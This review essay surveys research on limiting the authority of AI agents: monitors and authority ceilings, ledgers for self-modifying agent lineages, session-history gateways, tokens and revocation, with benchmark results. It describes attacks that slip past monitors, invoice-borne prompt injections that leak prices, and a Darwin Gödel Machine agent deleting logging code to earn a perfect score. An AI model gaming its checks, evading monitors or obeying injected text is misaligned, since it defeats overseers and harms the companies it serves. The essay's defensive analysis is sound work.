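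The same study offers some evidence that change is worthwhile. In separate experiments, programs that had to pass the full tests after each rewrite ended up fully correct, and their running costs fell by more than 43% on average. This figure excludes the cost of testing, which could cancel the saving for a program that a company uses only a few times.

### Why changes cannot take an agent past its ceiling

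Zhang and Zhang prove that no change to an agent can produce a protected effect outside the ceilings that the user has issued. They call this non-amplification. The theorem has four premises:

- **Complete mediation:** every protected effect comes from an action that the monitor has allowed.
- **Sound requests:** an action never does more than the monitor thinks it will. If Req(a) is the set of effects the monitor sees in action a, and Eff(a) is the set that a really causes, then Eff(a) ⊆ Req(a).
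- **Contained authority:** all active authority, including any that the agent delegates, lies within a ceiling that the user issued.
- **Monitor integrity:** the agent can't alter the monitor.

The proof is short. The monitor allows an action only if everything it requests is in the active authority, so Req(a) ⊆ P. The active authority is always within the ceiling, so P ⊆ B. Putting these together gives

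Eff(a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B.

Since every protected effect comes from an allowed action, every protected effect lies within a ceiling. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's model, memory or tools, so it still applies after any of them changes.

The mathematics is simple, but making its premises true is difficult. Zhang and Zhang give an example in which the premise about sound requests fails. A coding agent may edit files and run tests but may not use the network. Its software then loads a new network tool without notifying the monitor. The agent runs a permitted test and sends the output to an outside server. The request looks like an ordinary test, so the monitor approves it. The agent can repeat this any number of times, even though the monitor applies its rules correctly each time.

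Even when all four premises hold, the theorem covers only individual effects, not the flow of information between them. The purchasing agent is allowed to read a confidential price list and to email a supplier, so it can put the prices in the email without exceeding its ceiling. It also stays within the ceiling if it pays the wrong approved supplier.

Changes that are harmless one at a time can also be dangerous together. An agent might add a software package and later edit a configuration file, and the two changes might jointly open a network connection. Zhang and Zhang call this compositional drift and regard it as the main problem their model leaves open. They also have no general method for choosing a ceiling. If the company sets it high enough for every possible job, it gives little protection, but if it is too low, the agent keeps stopping to ask for more. They haven't yet measured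 how often either happens.

Some experimental evidence supports putting the check outside the agent. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested a guard that checked each action as a program ran, and it prevented unauthorised effects even when the rewritten programs were faulty. The programs still sometimes failed to do work they were allowed to do, as one would expect, because a fixed limit can stop bad actions without making an agent competent.

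### Why a good record cannot raise the ceiling

Companies often give a new employee more responsibility after a few months of good work, and some recommend doing the same with AI agents. Zhang and Zhang accept this below a fixed ceiling on the agent's authority, but not as a way to raise the ceiling, because the agent often produces the evidence used to decide its promotion.

Suppose the company lets the purchasing agent make payments of up to 20 units, raises the limit to 100 after 50 correct payments, and raises it to 10,000 after another 500. An attacker who controls the agent can make 550 correct payments and then steal 10,000, so the lower limits only delay the theft. They still help against honest mistakes, since an incompetent agent would probably not reach the 10,000 limit.

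One agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine tampered with the evidence used to score it. The system's language model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its results instead of using the tool, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked the system to fix this. Their scoring program relied on special markers that the agent's software wrote in its logs whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had invented the tool call. One agent removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the scoring program found no invented calls and gave the agent a perfect score of 2.0 after only two rounds of changes. The next best agent, which had made real progress on the problem, scored 1.67.

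A company that promoted the highest-scoring agent would have chosen the one that disabled the test. The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible. They found the cheating by reading the changes themselves.

To get a security limit below the ceiling, the company therefore has to require something the agent can't produce, such as a manager's signature, an outside audit or a test the agent can't run on itself. Zhang and Zhang also suggest withdrawing permissions the agent hasn't used for a while, since otherwise its active authority tends to rise to the ceiling and stay there. Withdrawing them reduces the harm from mistakes, but an attacker can earn the permissions back the same way as before.

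### How two approved successors can spend 200 units

Zhang and Zhang leave open what happens when one agent becomes several. Zhu and Wang argue that a ceiling on each successor is not enough in that case. In their example, an agent with a budget of 100 units has two successors that have 200 between them, even though both contain only harmless changes and stay within the same envelope and ceiling.

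This doesn't contradict the theorem, because every payment is of a kind the company allowed and each successor keeps to its own budget. But their combined spending exceeds the total allowed, which no check on a single agent can detect. Permissions can combine similarly. If one successor keeps the right to read salary records and the other keeps the right to email outsiders, together they can send out the salaries, although nobody authorised that.

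Zhu and Wang's solution is a ledger outside the agents, which records who descends from whom and how much each has spent. A separate program, the broker, checks every protected effect against it. For a budget, the ledger preserves the rule

amount already spent + amounts that all active generations may still spend ≤ original budget.

The amount spent includes spending by retired generations. The ledger also keeps a limit on how much authority the whole population may hold at one time. That limit stays in place even if the company issues a new grant.

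### How the ledger replaces, divides and revokes agents

Suppose the purchasing agent has spent 25 of its 100 units and the company wants to install a new version. Zhu and Wang call this kind of handover authorization succession, and it takes four steps:

1. **Quarantine.** The new version runs in isolation. The ledger records its parent, a new serial number and a hash of its manifest, but the broker refuses all its protected effects.
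2. **Independent evidence.** A certifier approves this exact version. The ledger checks that the certifier and whoever proposed the version answer to different authorities. It compares the authorities behind them and not their names, so an agent can't create five helpers and have them all vote for it.
3. **Reservation.** The ledger sets aside the remaining budget for the new version and blocks new payments by the old one. Otherwise the old version could spend money that the ledger had already promised to its successor.
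4. **Atomic replacement.** In a single transaction, the ledger disables the old version and activates the new one. If the computer crashes, it recovers to the state before the transaction or the state after it, and never to one in which both versions can pay.

The company uses a fork to replace one agent with two. The ledger disables the old agent and activates both successors in one transaction, and their budgets can't add up to more than the old agent had left. One might get 40 units and the other 35. If the first later forks, its successors must share what remains of its 40 units. Zhu and Wang prove by induction that this limit holds for a family tree of any depth, because each fork replaces one budget with several that add up to no more.

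Each generation's record contains the identifiers of all its ancestors. To revoke an ancestor, the ledger adds its identifier to a permanent list, a step called a cut. The broker then refuses any agent whose ancestry includes an identifier on the list, so nobody has to find the descendants or send them a message. If a sub-agent was offline during the cut and later tries to make a payment with its stored credentials, the broker refuses it. The company can use the same software again, but only under a new grant and after the old agents have stopped.

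Rollback also creates a new generation. If the company reinstalls last month's files, the agent gets a new serial number and needs new evidence, and the files' old approvals no longer count. Its budget is whatever the version it replaces had left, so rolling back doesn't restore money already spent.

The ledger bars self-certification, so records from a new version, or from anything it controls, are never enough to activate it. An agent that disabled its own test, like the one in the Darwin Gödel Machine, would therefore still need approval from someone else. The ledger can establish that this reviewer is independent but not that the review was any good, so a careless reviewer could still approve a bad version.

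### What Zhu and Wang tested

Zhu and Wang wrote out 32 decisions their prototype should make, 14 to allow and 18 to refuse. Twenty-four come from taking six parts of an agent, such as its code or memory policy, and changing each in four ways: a harmless rewrite, a reduction in authority, an increase in authority, and an attempt to weaken the controls. The other eight cover events such as replacement, forking, rollback and self-certification.

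The prototype got all 32 right. Zhu and Wang compared this with simplified versions of four other rules:

| Rule | Correct decisions out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Authority continues as long as the session does | 14 |
| Any change to the agent cancels its authority | 18 |
| Revoking a delegation cancels everything that depends on it | 23 |
| Each successor has the same fixed ceiling | 29 |
| Zhu and Wang's ledger | 32 |

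The fixed ceiling did well but missed the duplicated budget and two cases involving authority from revoked or earlier generations. The rule that any change cancels authority blocked everything, including the 14 changes it should have allowed. These scores shouldn't be read as success rates, because Zhu and Wang chose the cases and wrote the simplified alternatives. The fixed ceiling would have scored much worse on a set with more forks.

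Zhu and Wang ran each decision twice, once through direct commands and once through a message queue, and all 64 replays gave the right answer. Both routes led to the same ledger, so this shows that the way commands arrive makes no difference, but it adds little evidence about the rules themselves. A separately written checker accepted the records of all 64 replays and rejected 28 records that Zhu and Wang had falsified.

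The crash tests are more informative. Zhu and Wang stopped the program at 16 different points while it was saving a replacement. It recovered to the state before the replacement 12 times and to the state after it four times, always with exactly one active version. They also tried 32 orders of events in which two successors competed for the same place. One successor won each time, and the ledger rejected the old version afterwards. The commands arrived one at a time, so the result may not hold for a ledger that runs on several computers and receives simultaneous requests.

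Finally, they connected the ledger to two public systems. They used the Darwin Gödel Machine's editing tool to make one change, which they had written themselves, and started the changed agent as a new process. The ledger activated the changed agent and refused its predecessor. They did not run the full self-improvement process. The other system, OurArk, produced a descendant that differed from its parent in 162 of 176 inherited files, and the ledger again handled the replacement correctly.

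### What the proofs and the prototype leave out

Zhu and Wang's proofs depend on ten assumptions, including complete mediation, a ledger that never loses or reorders records, and a full account of every agent's ancestry. Another is that the ledger can identify who is sending it commands. The prototype doesn't check this. It compares hashes and looks up which authority each certifier claims to answer to, but doesn't verify signatures or make callers prove they hold a key. Anyone who could reach the prototype could presumably pose as an independent certifier, so a company would have to add these checks before using it.

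The prototype is also stricter than the example of the two successors suggests, because it never lets two active agents hold the same permission. The company couldn't give both purchasing agents the right to pay suppliers and would have to split that right, perhaps by letting one agent pay the suppliers from A to M and the other pay the rest. In the general model, two agents can share a permission if the original grant allowed two holders.

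Each agent can inherit authority from only one parent, but the ledger can probably still support newer self-improving systems that draw on several agents, because it tracks the origin of an agent's code separately from the origin of its authority. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), for instance, compares the work of several agents from different lines of descent before it edits one of them. Merging two agents' budgets requires a new grant.

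Zhu and Wang both list the company Accentrust and a university as affiliations. Tests by people who didn't design the ledger would be valuable, especially tests with attacks that Zhu and Wang didn't think of.

### Can every effect pass through a check?

The ceiling and the ledger both require complete mediation, meaning that the agent cannot act without going through the monitor or broker. It is easy to overestimate how complete mediation is. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gateway, built into an operating system, that checks agents' tool calls. Its first version came with a claim that the gateway covered all 123 paths from the agent to the system. The author later rebuilt the test, found 59 paths, of which the gateway covered 43, and withdrew the claim. All the tool calls went through the gateway, but six kinds of direct request to the operating system did not.

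Gaps like this arise because an agent usually has several ways to do the same thing. A company may require approval when the agent deletes a file with its file tool, but forget that the agent can also delete files by typing a command. *Metis* (2026), a system for checking agents' tool calls, therefore treats listing the paths it covers as part of the checking. *Kairos* (2026) points out a more basic limitation of monitors that watch only tool calls. They can detect the actions that the agent declares, but a program that the agent has written can do other things.

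The usual remedy is for the operator to isolate the agent so that it can reach outside systems only through the monitor. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) explains why checking the tools isn't enough without this isolation. If the agent has another way into a mailbox, it can delete messages while an approved tool is reading them, which makes the monitor's prediction of what the tool will do wrong.

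Operating systems can already provide much of this isolation. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) describes how to force all of a tool's network traffic through a gate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool to the gate, the operating system blocks its traffic. Files, shared memory and messages between programs on the same machine need further rules. *AgentBouncer* (2026) works at a lower level, intercepting the requests that programs make to the operating system before it carries them out.

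A check at that level is hard to bypass, but it has less information about what an action means. It can detect a program opening a connection to the bank, but it can't read the amount or the supplier if the message is encrypted. AgentBouncer partly makes up for this by giving a language model the task and the tool call and asking whether a request is necessary and safe. This probably catches many attacks that fixed rules would miss, but it makes the limit only as reliable as the model's judgement, whereas the theorem needs a monitor that never underestimates what an action will do.

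Kairos can also hold back an effect in doubtful cases and decide later. The purchasing agent could prepare a payment and carry on working while the monitor waits for more information. If the monitor then refuses the payment, it has to notify the agent, or the agent will go on as if the supplier had received the money.

How realistic complete mediation is depends mostly on the effect. It is quite realistic for payments. If the company keeps the bank credentials in the broker and never gives them to the agent, no code the agent writes and no tool it installs can pay anyone directly. The same method works for deleting database records or sending email from the company's address. Complete mediation is much less realistic for everything a coding agent might do with a command line and an open internet connection, because the agent can send data to almost any website it can reach. A company would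 do better to put the few effects it most needs to control behind a broker than to claim that it controls them all.

Even for payments, the broker has to consult the ledger every time, as well as checking that the token is genuine. Since the token was issued, a sibling may have spent the shared budget, or the company may have revoked their common ancestor. If the ledger is unavailable, the broker has to refuse the payment.

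## Is a valid token enough to allow an action?

A broker that checks a ledger before every payment relies on information that isn't in the token. Many engineers would rather avoid this. They think a service should need only the token and the request, and should allow the action if the token is genuine, unexpired and narrow in scope. Others think the decision must also depend on what the agent has already done and why it is acting now.

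*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) favours the simpler test of whether the token is valid. It would keep the agent's keys in a separate security module, so that an injected instruction can't make the language model reveal them. Kasselman and colleagues also bar the model from accessing credentials. However, their draft doesn't cover how to turn an agent's mission, such as "deal with this week's invoices", into a list of permissions. If that list is wrong, a valid token can still allow the wrong actions.

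### Two permitted actions that leak data together

Neither a fixed ceiling nor narrow tokens stop the purchasing agent from emailing confidential prices to a supplier. Suppose one token lets the agent read supplier records, which include agreed prices, and another lets it email suppliers. A supplier hides a line in an invoice asking for "the usual price comparison with other vendors", and the agent reads the records and emails them to that supplier. Both tokens are valid, and the records service and the mail server are each correct to allow the request, given the information available to them. The company could withhold one of the tokens, but the agent needs both to settle an ordinary price dispute.

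*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses a software example to show that a check cannot solve this problem unless it has a record of the agent's earlier actions. While diagnosing a fault, an agent may install new code or redirect users' traffic, but it may not expose users to code that nobody has reviewed. Redirecting traffic is therefore harmless if the agent has not changed the code, but forbidden if it has just done so. The request is identical in both cases, so a fixed list of allowed actions will either block harmless work or let the unreviewed code through.

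An issuer could withhold the second token once the agent has used the first, but it would then have to track what the agent did. The argument for memory is therefore sound, but how much overhead the memory adds is a practical question.

The reason for an action can also change while the permission stays the same. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examines the source code of eight agent products to see what they store when a user approves an action. Codex keeps the beginning of the command, Gemini CLI keeps the command's name, and Goose keeps only the tool's identity. A Goose user who approves one harmless use of a tool may therefore also be approving later uses for different purposes.

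*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes checking whether the user's current request justifies a call, in addition to checking the agent's credentials. The system derives a policy from the request, and this policy can narrow the agent's existing permissions but never widen them. An individual draft submitted to the IETF in April 2026 similarly calls for authorization systems to evaluate each interaction independently, with its context and intended action. That would help with stale approvals, but it would miss the price leak if "independently" meant without the agent's history.

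### Bounded Agents: forbidden combinations

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), from August, keeps a history of each session outside the agent. The session starts with a signed scope

S = (R, A, D, X),

where R is the set of resources the agent may use, A the types of action it may take, D the classes of data it may handle, and X the pairs of action types it may not combine. When the agent delegates, a gateway combines its scope with the one for the sub-agent's role:

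S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

Permissions can only shrink, and prohibitions accumulate. The session also has budgets for things like irreversible effects, computing cost and "blast radius", a score for potential damage. What a parent has already used counts against its sub-agent's budgets, so the sub-agent can never reach more than its parent could. Muruaga proves this for a single chain, while the population ledger also limits what several successors can do together.

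Before each action, the gateway makes six checks:

1. The agent has a verified place in the delegation chain.
2. The action fits the scope and budgets and doesn't complete a forbidden combination.
3. The request belongs to this session and task.
4. A person has approved the action, if its impact is high.
5. The gateway can reach its log.
6. The action fits the task that the user declared at the start.

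The main theorem concerns the second check. If every forbidden outcome requires at least one pair of action types listed in X, no sequence of allowed actions can produce one. For example, suppose a leak requires both reading records and sending external email, and X lists that pair. Once either action is in the history, the gateway refuses the other.

The proof assumes that X is complete and doesn't change during the session. It also assumes that the gateway handles requests one at a time. If it handled them in parallel, one sub-agent could read while another sends, and the gateway would check each action against a history that lacks the other. Checking pairs of actions can also miss longer routes, such as reading a record, copying it into a file and sending the file through an internal channel. Muruaga therefore also lets the company forbid ordered sequences of three or more actions.

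Defining a leak as a pair of actions is crude. Once the purchasing agent has read the supplier records, the rule blocks all external email for the rest of the session, even an honest reply about a price. The user can lift the rule by declaring in advance that the task needs both actions, but that session then loses the rule's protection. Much of the purchasing agent's ordinary work would need this exception.

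Muruaga tested the gateway on three public benchmarks. AgentDojo gives agents simulated banking, travel, office and chat tasks, with hostile instructions hidden in the material. Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call, so the result didn't depend on whether the model followed the hidden instructions. This is a reasonable way to test a gateway, since Muruaga cites a competition with 272,000 attacks in which all 13 leading models followed some of the hostile instructions. The other two benchmarks, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, supplied fixed attacks for the gateway to allow or refuse.

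| Attack | Success without the gateway | Success with the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft, InjecAgent | 100% | 0% |
| Direct harm, InjecAgent | 100% | 60.4% |
| Disruptive attacks, Agent Security Bench | 100% | 0% |
| Stealthy attacks, Agent Security Bench | 100% | 30% |
| Data theft, AgentDojo | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| Destruction, AgentDojo | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, AgentDojo | 90.5% | 12.1% |

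Direct harm remained common because a single harmful action within the agent's scope doesn't complete a forbidden combination. The zeros also depend on the list of forbidden combinations being complete. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of the InjecAgent data thefts succeeded.

The gateway also blocked useful work. On AgentDojo, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of users' tasks that the agent completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve those actions. The check took 0.24 milliseconds or less in 99% of cases, on an idle laptop and without network or log-storage delays.

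These results don't show that memory stopped the attacks. Muruaga also ran Progent, an earlier system that applies rules to individual tool calls, on the AgentDojo tasks with hand-written rules. Progent let no attacks through either, and in the two domains compared, users' tasks succeeded about as often. AgentDojo may contain few attacks that only a history can expose.

### AgentCap: a new token for each request

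*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), from November, keeps tokens but takes the current situation into account when issuing them. The agent asks for a token each time it wants to use a tool, and the token has 13 fields:

- its own identifier, the agent, the session, the action, the resource and the declared intent
- the issue time, the expiry time and the number of calls it allows
- the agent's trust score at issue, the permissions it must already hold, and the groups of permissions it may not hold together
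- a reference to the audit record

A policy engine issues the token only if seven conditions hold. The system must not have locked the agent out, the tool must be in the catalogue, and the policy must permit the declared intent for that tool. The agent needs a high enough trust score and any prerequisite permissions. The new token must not complete a forbidden combination, and sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, must come from a trusted source.

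A gateway then checks the signature, expiry time, revocation status and number of calls left. It also checks that the right agent is presenting the token and that the request matches the token's action and resource. The signature is valid anywhere, but the gateway needs up-to-date records to check revocation and remaining calls.

An agent can derive a token for a helper only if

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d,

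where a is the action, r the resource, b the number of calls, e the expiry time and d the number of further delegations allowed. The marks indicate the helper's values. The purchasing agent can thus give a helper fewer calls and less time, but it can't narrow "pay suppliers" to "pay this supplier", as it could with a macaroon. Like AIP's limits, the relation doesn't cap what several helpers receive in total.

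The check on arguments covers attacks that Bounded Agents leaves to other systems. AgentCap blocks a payment if the account number appears only in the text of an invoice, but the payment can go ahead if the number is also in a supplier register the company trusts. A genuine new supplier would have to wait until someone added it to the register.

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes a system, SARA, to close a possible loophole in such checks. An agent might copy the account number into its notes, where it would later seem to be part of the agent's own history. SARA records where the number first came from, so repetition alone can't make it trustworthy.

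The declared intent is weaker evidence because it comes from the model. A compromised agent can falsely claim to be paying a bill, and the policy only restricts which claims go with which tools. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) uses a language model to draft short-lived permissions from the user's request and other sources, but a fixed program has to accept them before they take effect.

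AgentCap's trust score might let an attacker stop a company from paying its bills, even if the attacker couldn't steal any money. The score starts at 0.8 and loses 30% of its value after each refusal or abnormal result, so it falls to 0.56, 0.392 and then 0.274, when the system locks the agent out. Each normal result closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1. The sample banking policy requires a score of 0.8 to send money, so with these settings a single refusal would stop payments until the agent had produced 79 normal results.

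Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao left the models free to follow or ignore the injected instructions. They ran 949 attacks from AgentDojo alongside 97 tasks without attacks, and 1,054 attacks from InjecAgent alongside 51 tasks without attacks. They ran each condition once.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Change in tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
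| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 69.9% | −3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 69.9% | −2.0 points |

Issuing a token took about 0.07 milliseconds and checking it about 0.08. The loss of useful work was small, but the researchers wrote the AgentDojo policies using the descriptions of the users' tasks. They froze the policies before the tests and included no rules against particular attacks, so the security test was fair. A company that can't list its agents' tasks so precisely should expect to block more of them.

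### AID-Guard: between approval and effect

*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, August 2026) deals with how an outcome can differ from what the user approved even after a check has succeeded. Suppose a user approves a reimbursement email to one person. A compromised program might change the recipient just before the email is sent, or the confirmation might get lost afterward, so that the agent sends the email again.

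AID-Guard records the exact request, sets aside one use of the permission and issues a single-use capability. The program that holds the credentials claims this capability. At the moment of sending, it compares the request with the approved version and checks the current state at the provider. If no reply comes, that use stays reserved. The system allows one replacement only after the provider has confirmed that nothing happened and has blocked late delivery of the first request. If the provider can't do both, the case stays open until someone establishes what happened.

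Tong and colleagues first submitted 44 attacks directly, as if the attacker fully controlled the agent. All 44 succeeded without AID-Guard, and none succeeded with it. AID-Guard also allowed all 44 matching legitimate requests. They then gave two models 48 ordinary tasks and 144 tasks with injected instructions. With AID-Guard, harmful effects fell from one to zero for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from seven to zero for Qwen3 Max.

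AID-Guard reduced the number of ordinary tasks completed from 41 to 20 for DeepSeek and from 42 to 25 for Qwen, drops of 43.8 and 35.4 percentage points. It accepted only the exact calls in the benchmark's own solutions, once each, so it often refused an agent that used different arguments. Tong and colleagues call this a stress test and don't recommend it as a default. In a later run, they approved types of call instead and allowed three uses of each. DeepSeek then completed 22 tasks and Qwen 26, compared with 12 and 17 under the exact rule in the same run. None of the 864 attack episodes in that run caused harm.

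AID-Guard raised the median time for an operation from 2.9 to 6.8 seconds. Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text in the model's input and adds much less overhead, also prevented all harm in DeepSeek's 144 injection tasks, and 41 of the 48 ordinary tasks still worked. But when the researchers told Qwen to carry out the 44 attacks, Spotlighting allowed 29 harmful outcomes and AID-Guard allowed none. AID-Guard's extra overhead is worthwhile only if the company expects the model itself to fail.

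### Resources an agent acquires while working

An agent can also gain authority that no existing token describes. For example, the purchasing agent might sign up for a free supplier-lookup service and receive a key that can also change the company's supplier records. Zhu and Wang, who designed the population ledger, deal with this in a second paper, *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026).

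In Zhu and Wang's main example, a task is allowed to spend 20 dollars on an isolated, read-only computer. The order, price and receipt are all correct, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks. Zhu and Wang prove that a check limited to the transaction records can't reliably distinguish this purchase from a safe one, because the records may be identical. A list of allowed actions that has no memory has the same problem.

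Their broker therefore puts every new resource in quarantine, where the agent can't use it. A separate program finds out from the provider what the resource can do. The broker activates the resource only if adding it to everything the agent and its relatives already hold would stay within the limits. One such limit might let an agent hold a key for reading sensitive data or a key for publishing, but not both. The agent never receives the key itself, only a reference to it, and the broker checks again at each use. A key that still works counts towards the limit even if the company has received a refund.

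Zhu and Wang's prototype accepted all 20 harmless cases and refused all 40 unsafe ones. In a further 18 cases, 12 of which used real software containers on a local machine, both harmless tasks finished and none of the 16 unsafe attempts started anything it shouldn't have. A full sequence of decisions took about two milliseconds, excluding storage and network time. Zhu and Wang wrote the cases themselves, and the tests don't show how much real work a quarantine would delay.

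The quarantine could delay a lot of work if providers don't supply the necessary information. Zhu and Wang compared 32 parts of public protocols and benchmarks with the 39 facts their broker needs, and 1,230 of the resulting 1,248 entries were unavailable. Some cloud companies already handle one case well, such as AWS, which requires one permission to start a server and another to attach a particular role to it.

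### The cost of keeping state

Supporters of tokens can reply that all these systems give up offline verification. A bank can check an AIP token while every other company's servers are down, but Muruaga's gateway blocks every action if it can't reach its log, and AID-Guard can't proceed if it loses its database. The very short delays for Bounded Agents and AgentCap also exclude the time to reach a shared record over a network. When eight programs wrote to AID-Guard's database at once, the 99th-percentile delay rose from 0.7 to 105 milliseconds, even on one machine.

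It is also hard to decide how long the memory should last. Muruaga tried 24 attack variants designed with full knowledge of the rules. The gateway stopped 23 and allowed one, in which the agent read data in one session and sent it in another. A permanent history would block that attack, but an agent that had once read the price list might then never be able to email a supplier again.

Rules that depend on history are also easy to get wrong. *Agenra* (2026) considers an agent that may delete files A and B once each. The system searches the agent's permissions in order, starting with one deletion of B, followed by one of A. Suppose an administrator tries to loosen the policy by widening the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B. It can also delete A a second time, which the policy was meant to forbid.

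The objection about offline checks is weaker when the agent deals with another company. A supplier's server doesn't need a record of what the purchasing agent has read, because the purchasing company's gateway can check that history before a message leaves. The supplier can then check the token offline. This works as long as the agent can't send messages by another route. It works less well for agents that several companies run together, because no single gateway has the whole history.

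A valid token is nearly enough to allow a payment of a fixed amount to a fixed supplier, although the bank must still record that the agent has used it. It isn't enough for an agent that can both read confidential data and send external messages.

### An experiment that would settle it

The existing tests don't show how much the extra state helps, because they use different models, rules and attacks. A better experiment would give the same agents the same tasks under three arrangements: narrow tokens with strict rules for each call, the same tokens and rules plus a session history, and all of these plus a check at the moment the action takes effect. One team would write all the rules without seeing the test tasks. Many of the tasks should require the agent to read confidential data and then write to outsiders, because the two sides disagree about these tasks.

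Outside attackers would know the rules and could spread an attack over several sessions and agents. The shared records would run on a real network and sometimes fail. For each arrangement, the researchers would count the successful attacks and the legitimate tasks blocked, and measure the delay, including while the records were failing. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attack in a thousand succeeds, an arrangement would have to stop all of about 3,000 independent attacks. If strict rules for each call stopped as many attacks as the session history and let through as much legitimate work, companies could do without the history. If attacks succeeded only where there was no history, stopping them would mean accepting the blocked tasks and added delay.

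## Does a short lifetime end an agent's authority in time?

A service that checks shared records before every action can learn immediately that a company has stopped an agent, but one that checks only tokens has to rely mainly on their expiry times. Supporters of short lifetimes think expiry is usually enough. Each service compares the expiry time with its own clock, so nobody has to find and notify every service that might accept the token. Expiry also limits the harm from a stolen token, even if nobody has noticed the theft.

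*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* suggests a token lifetime of about five minutes. The agent must get each new token from the issuer, which refuses if the company has withdrawn the agent's authority, so the company has to notify only the issuer.

### How long can a stopped agent keep acting?

Suppose the company stops the purchasing agent at a random moment, and the issuer immediately refuses it new tokens. The agent can still use its current token until it expires. On average, half the lifetime is left. If the company can also notify the services, and the message takes d seconds to arrive, a token with lifetime T remains usable for an average of

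d − d²/(2T).

This is slightly less than d because some tokens expire before the message arrives. The table assumes a delay of 30 seconds and a small group of agents that makes four calls a second.

| Arrangement | Longest exposure | Average exposure | Most calls after the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | 3,600 s | 1,800 s | 14,400 |
| Five-minute token | 300 s | 150 s | 1,200 |
| One-hour token with revocation | 30 s | 29.9 s | 120 |
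| Five-minute token with revocation | 30 s | 28.5 s | 120 |

A token's lifetime hardly matters if the revocation message arrives. If one message in a hundred is lost, the average exposure with one-hour tokens rises to about 48 seconds, and a company whose message is lost again waits up to an hour. With five-minute tokens, the average is still about 30 seconds and the longest wait is five minutes.

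*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026), a proposal for revoking delegations, suggests a more cautious budget of v(T + d) calls, where v is the number of calls per second, T is the token lifetime and d is the delay before the issuer learns of the revocation. This allows for an issuer that signs one more token just before it learns. At four calls per second, with five-minute tokens and a 30-second delay, the group could make 1,320 calls after the revocation.

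Shorter token lifetimes make agents depend more on the issuer. Ten thousand agents need about 33 renewals a second with five-minute tokens and about three with one-hour tokens. If agents renew only at expiry and the issuer is down for ten minutes, every agent with a five-minute token stops working, but only about a sixth of those with one-hour tokens do.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. In August 2025, thieves used stolen Drift tokens to copy those records. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that the theft may have affected.

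The thieves had plenty of time. Drift's owner, Salesloft, said they had access to its GitHub account between March and June (Infosecurity Magazine, *Salesloft*). They then entered Drift's AWS cloud environment and took the tokens. They copied Salesforce data from 8 August until at least 18 August. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App* reports that Salesloft revoked the connections between Drift and Salesforce on 20 August. Salesloft also asked customers to reconnect the two so that their old tokens would stop working, but Krebs on Security (2025) notes that it didn't mention the theft. Google made the theft public on 26 August.

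Twelve days passed between the first known theft and the revocation, so it makes little difference whether revocation itself takes five seconds or five minutes.

Shorter access tokens would probably not have ended the theft, even though a token that expires in an hour can't be used for ten days. The thieves also took refresh tokens, which software exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user again, and anyone with a working refresh token can keep renewing access. Tying the refresh tokens to a key might have ended the theft, if Salesloft had kept the key somewhere the thieves couldn't reach. CyberScoop reported in September that Salesloft had not explained how the thieves obtained the tokens or why they were in the cloud environment.

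Revoking Drift's tokens also didn't undo everything the thieves had gained. Paganini (2025), in *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign*, describes the thieves searching the stolen data for AWS keys and for tokens to Snowflake, a data-storage service. Those credentials kept working until their owners replaced them. The thieves had also opened a small number of Google mailboxes through a separate Drift connection, and Google had to shut that connection down itself. The security company Wiz advised customers to replace the credentials for every application connected to Drift.

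### Telling services that a token is no longer valid

Since 2013, an OAuth standard called RFC 7009 has let applications request that the issuer revoke a token. A service that checks every token with the issuer will then refuse it, but a service that verifies signatures offline will keep accepting it until it expires. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) cites a draft called Global Token Revocation, which would let an identity server request that an issuer revoke all of a user's tokens. The draft was still in progress in February.

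With the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), part of the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, a service subscribes to events about the users and sessions it deals with. If the company ends a session or changes a credential, the identity server sends the service a signed notice, and the service can cut off access before the token expires.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) uses the same framework to destroy an agent's keys, which it keeps in secure hardware, when the identity server sends a revocation notice. Its access tokens don't work without the agent's key, so destroying the key also makes unexpired tokens useless. This works even if the bank doesn't receive the notice, as long as the hardware does. An attacker who controls the agent's network connection could presumably block the notice, and the tokens would then work until they expired.

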